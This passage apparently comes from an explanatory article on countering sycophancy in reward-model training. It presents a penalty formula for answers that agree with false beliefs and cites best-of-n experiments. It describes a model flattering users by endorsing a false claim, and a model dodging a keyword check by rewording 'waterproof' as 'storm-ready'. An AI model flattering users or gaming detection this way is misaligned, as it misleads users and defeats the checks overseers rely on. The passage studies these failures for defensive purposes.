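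A developer can also correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from any answer that agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common:

penalty = beta × log(average of exp(reward/beta) for agreeing answers ÷ the same average for correcting answers)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the two-draft example, the penalty is one point at any value of beta. It cancels the reward model's error and keeps the flattering draft at 10%. The researchers have not tried the penalty in training, though they cite earlier work where a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

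The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. For the jacket, software can compare the word "waterproof" with the product record, but a model trained against that rule may switch to "storm-ready". Agreement is even harder to detect when a reply only leaves out an objection. Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler approach and showed the reward model a conversation in which the user had explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-n sampling with this version gave more truthful replies than with the ordinary reward model, but fewer than a perfect judge would have given.

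The calculated penalty also only prevents the mistake from becoming more frequent. The starting model would still repeat the marketing manager's mistake in one draft out of ten, and an editor would have to catch it.
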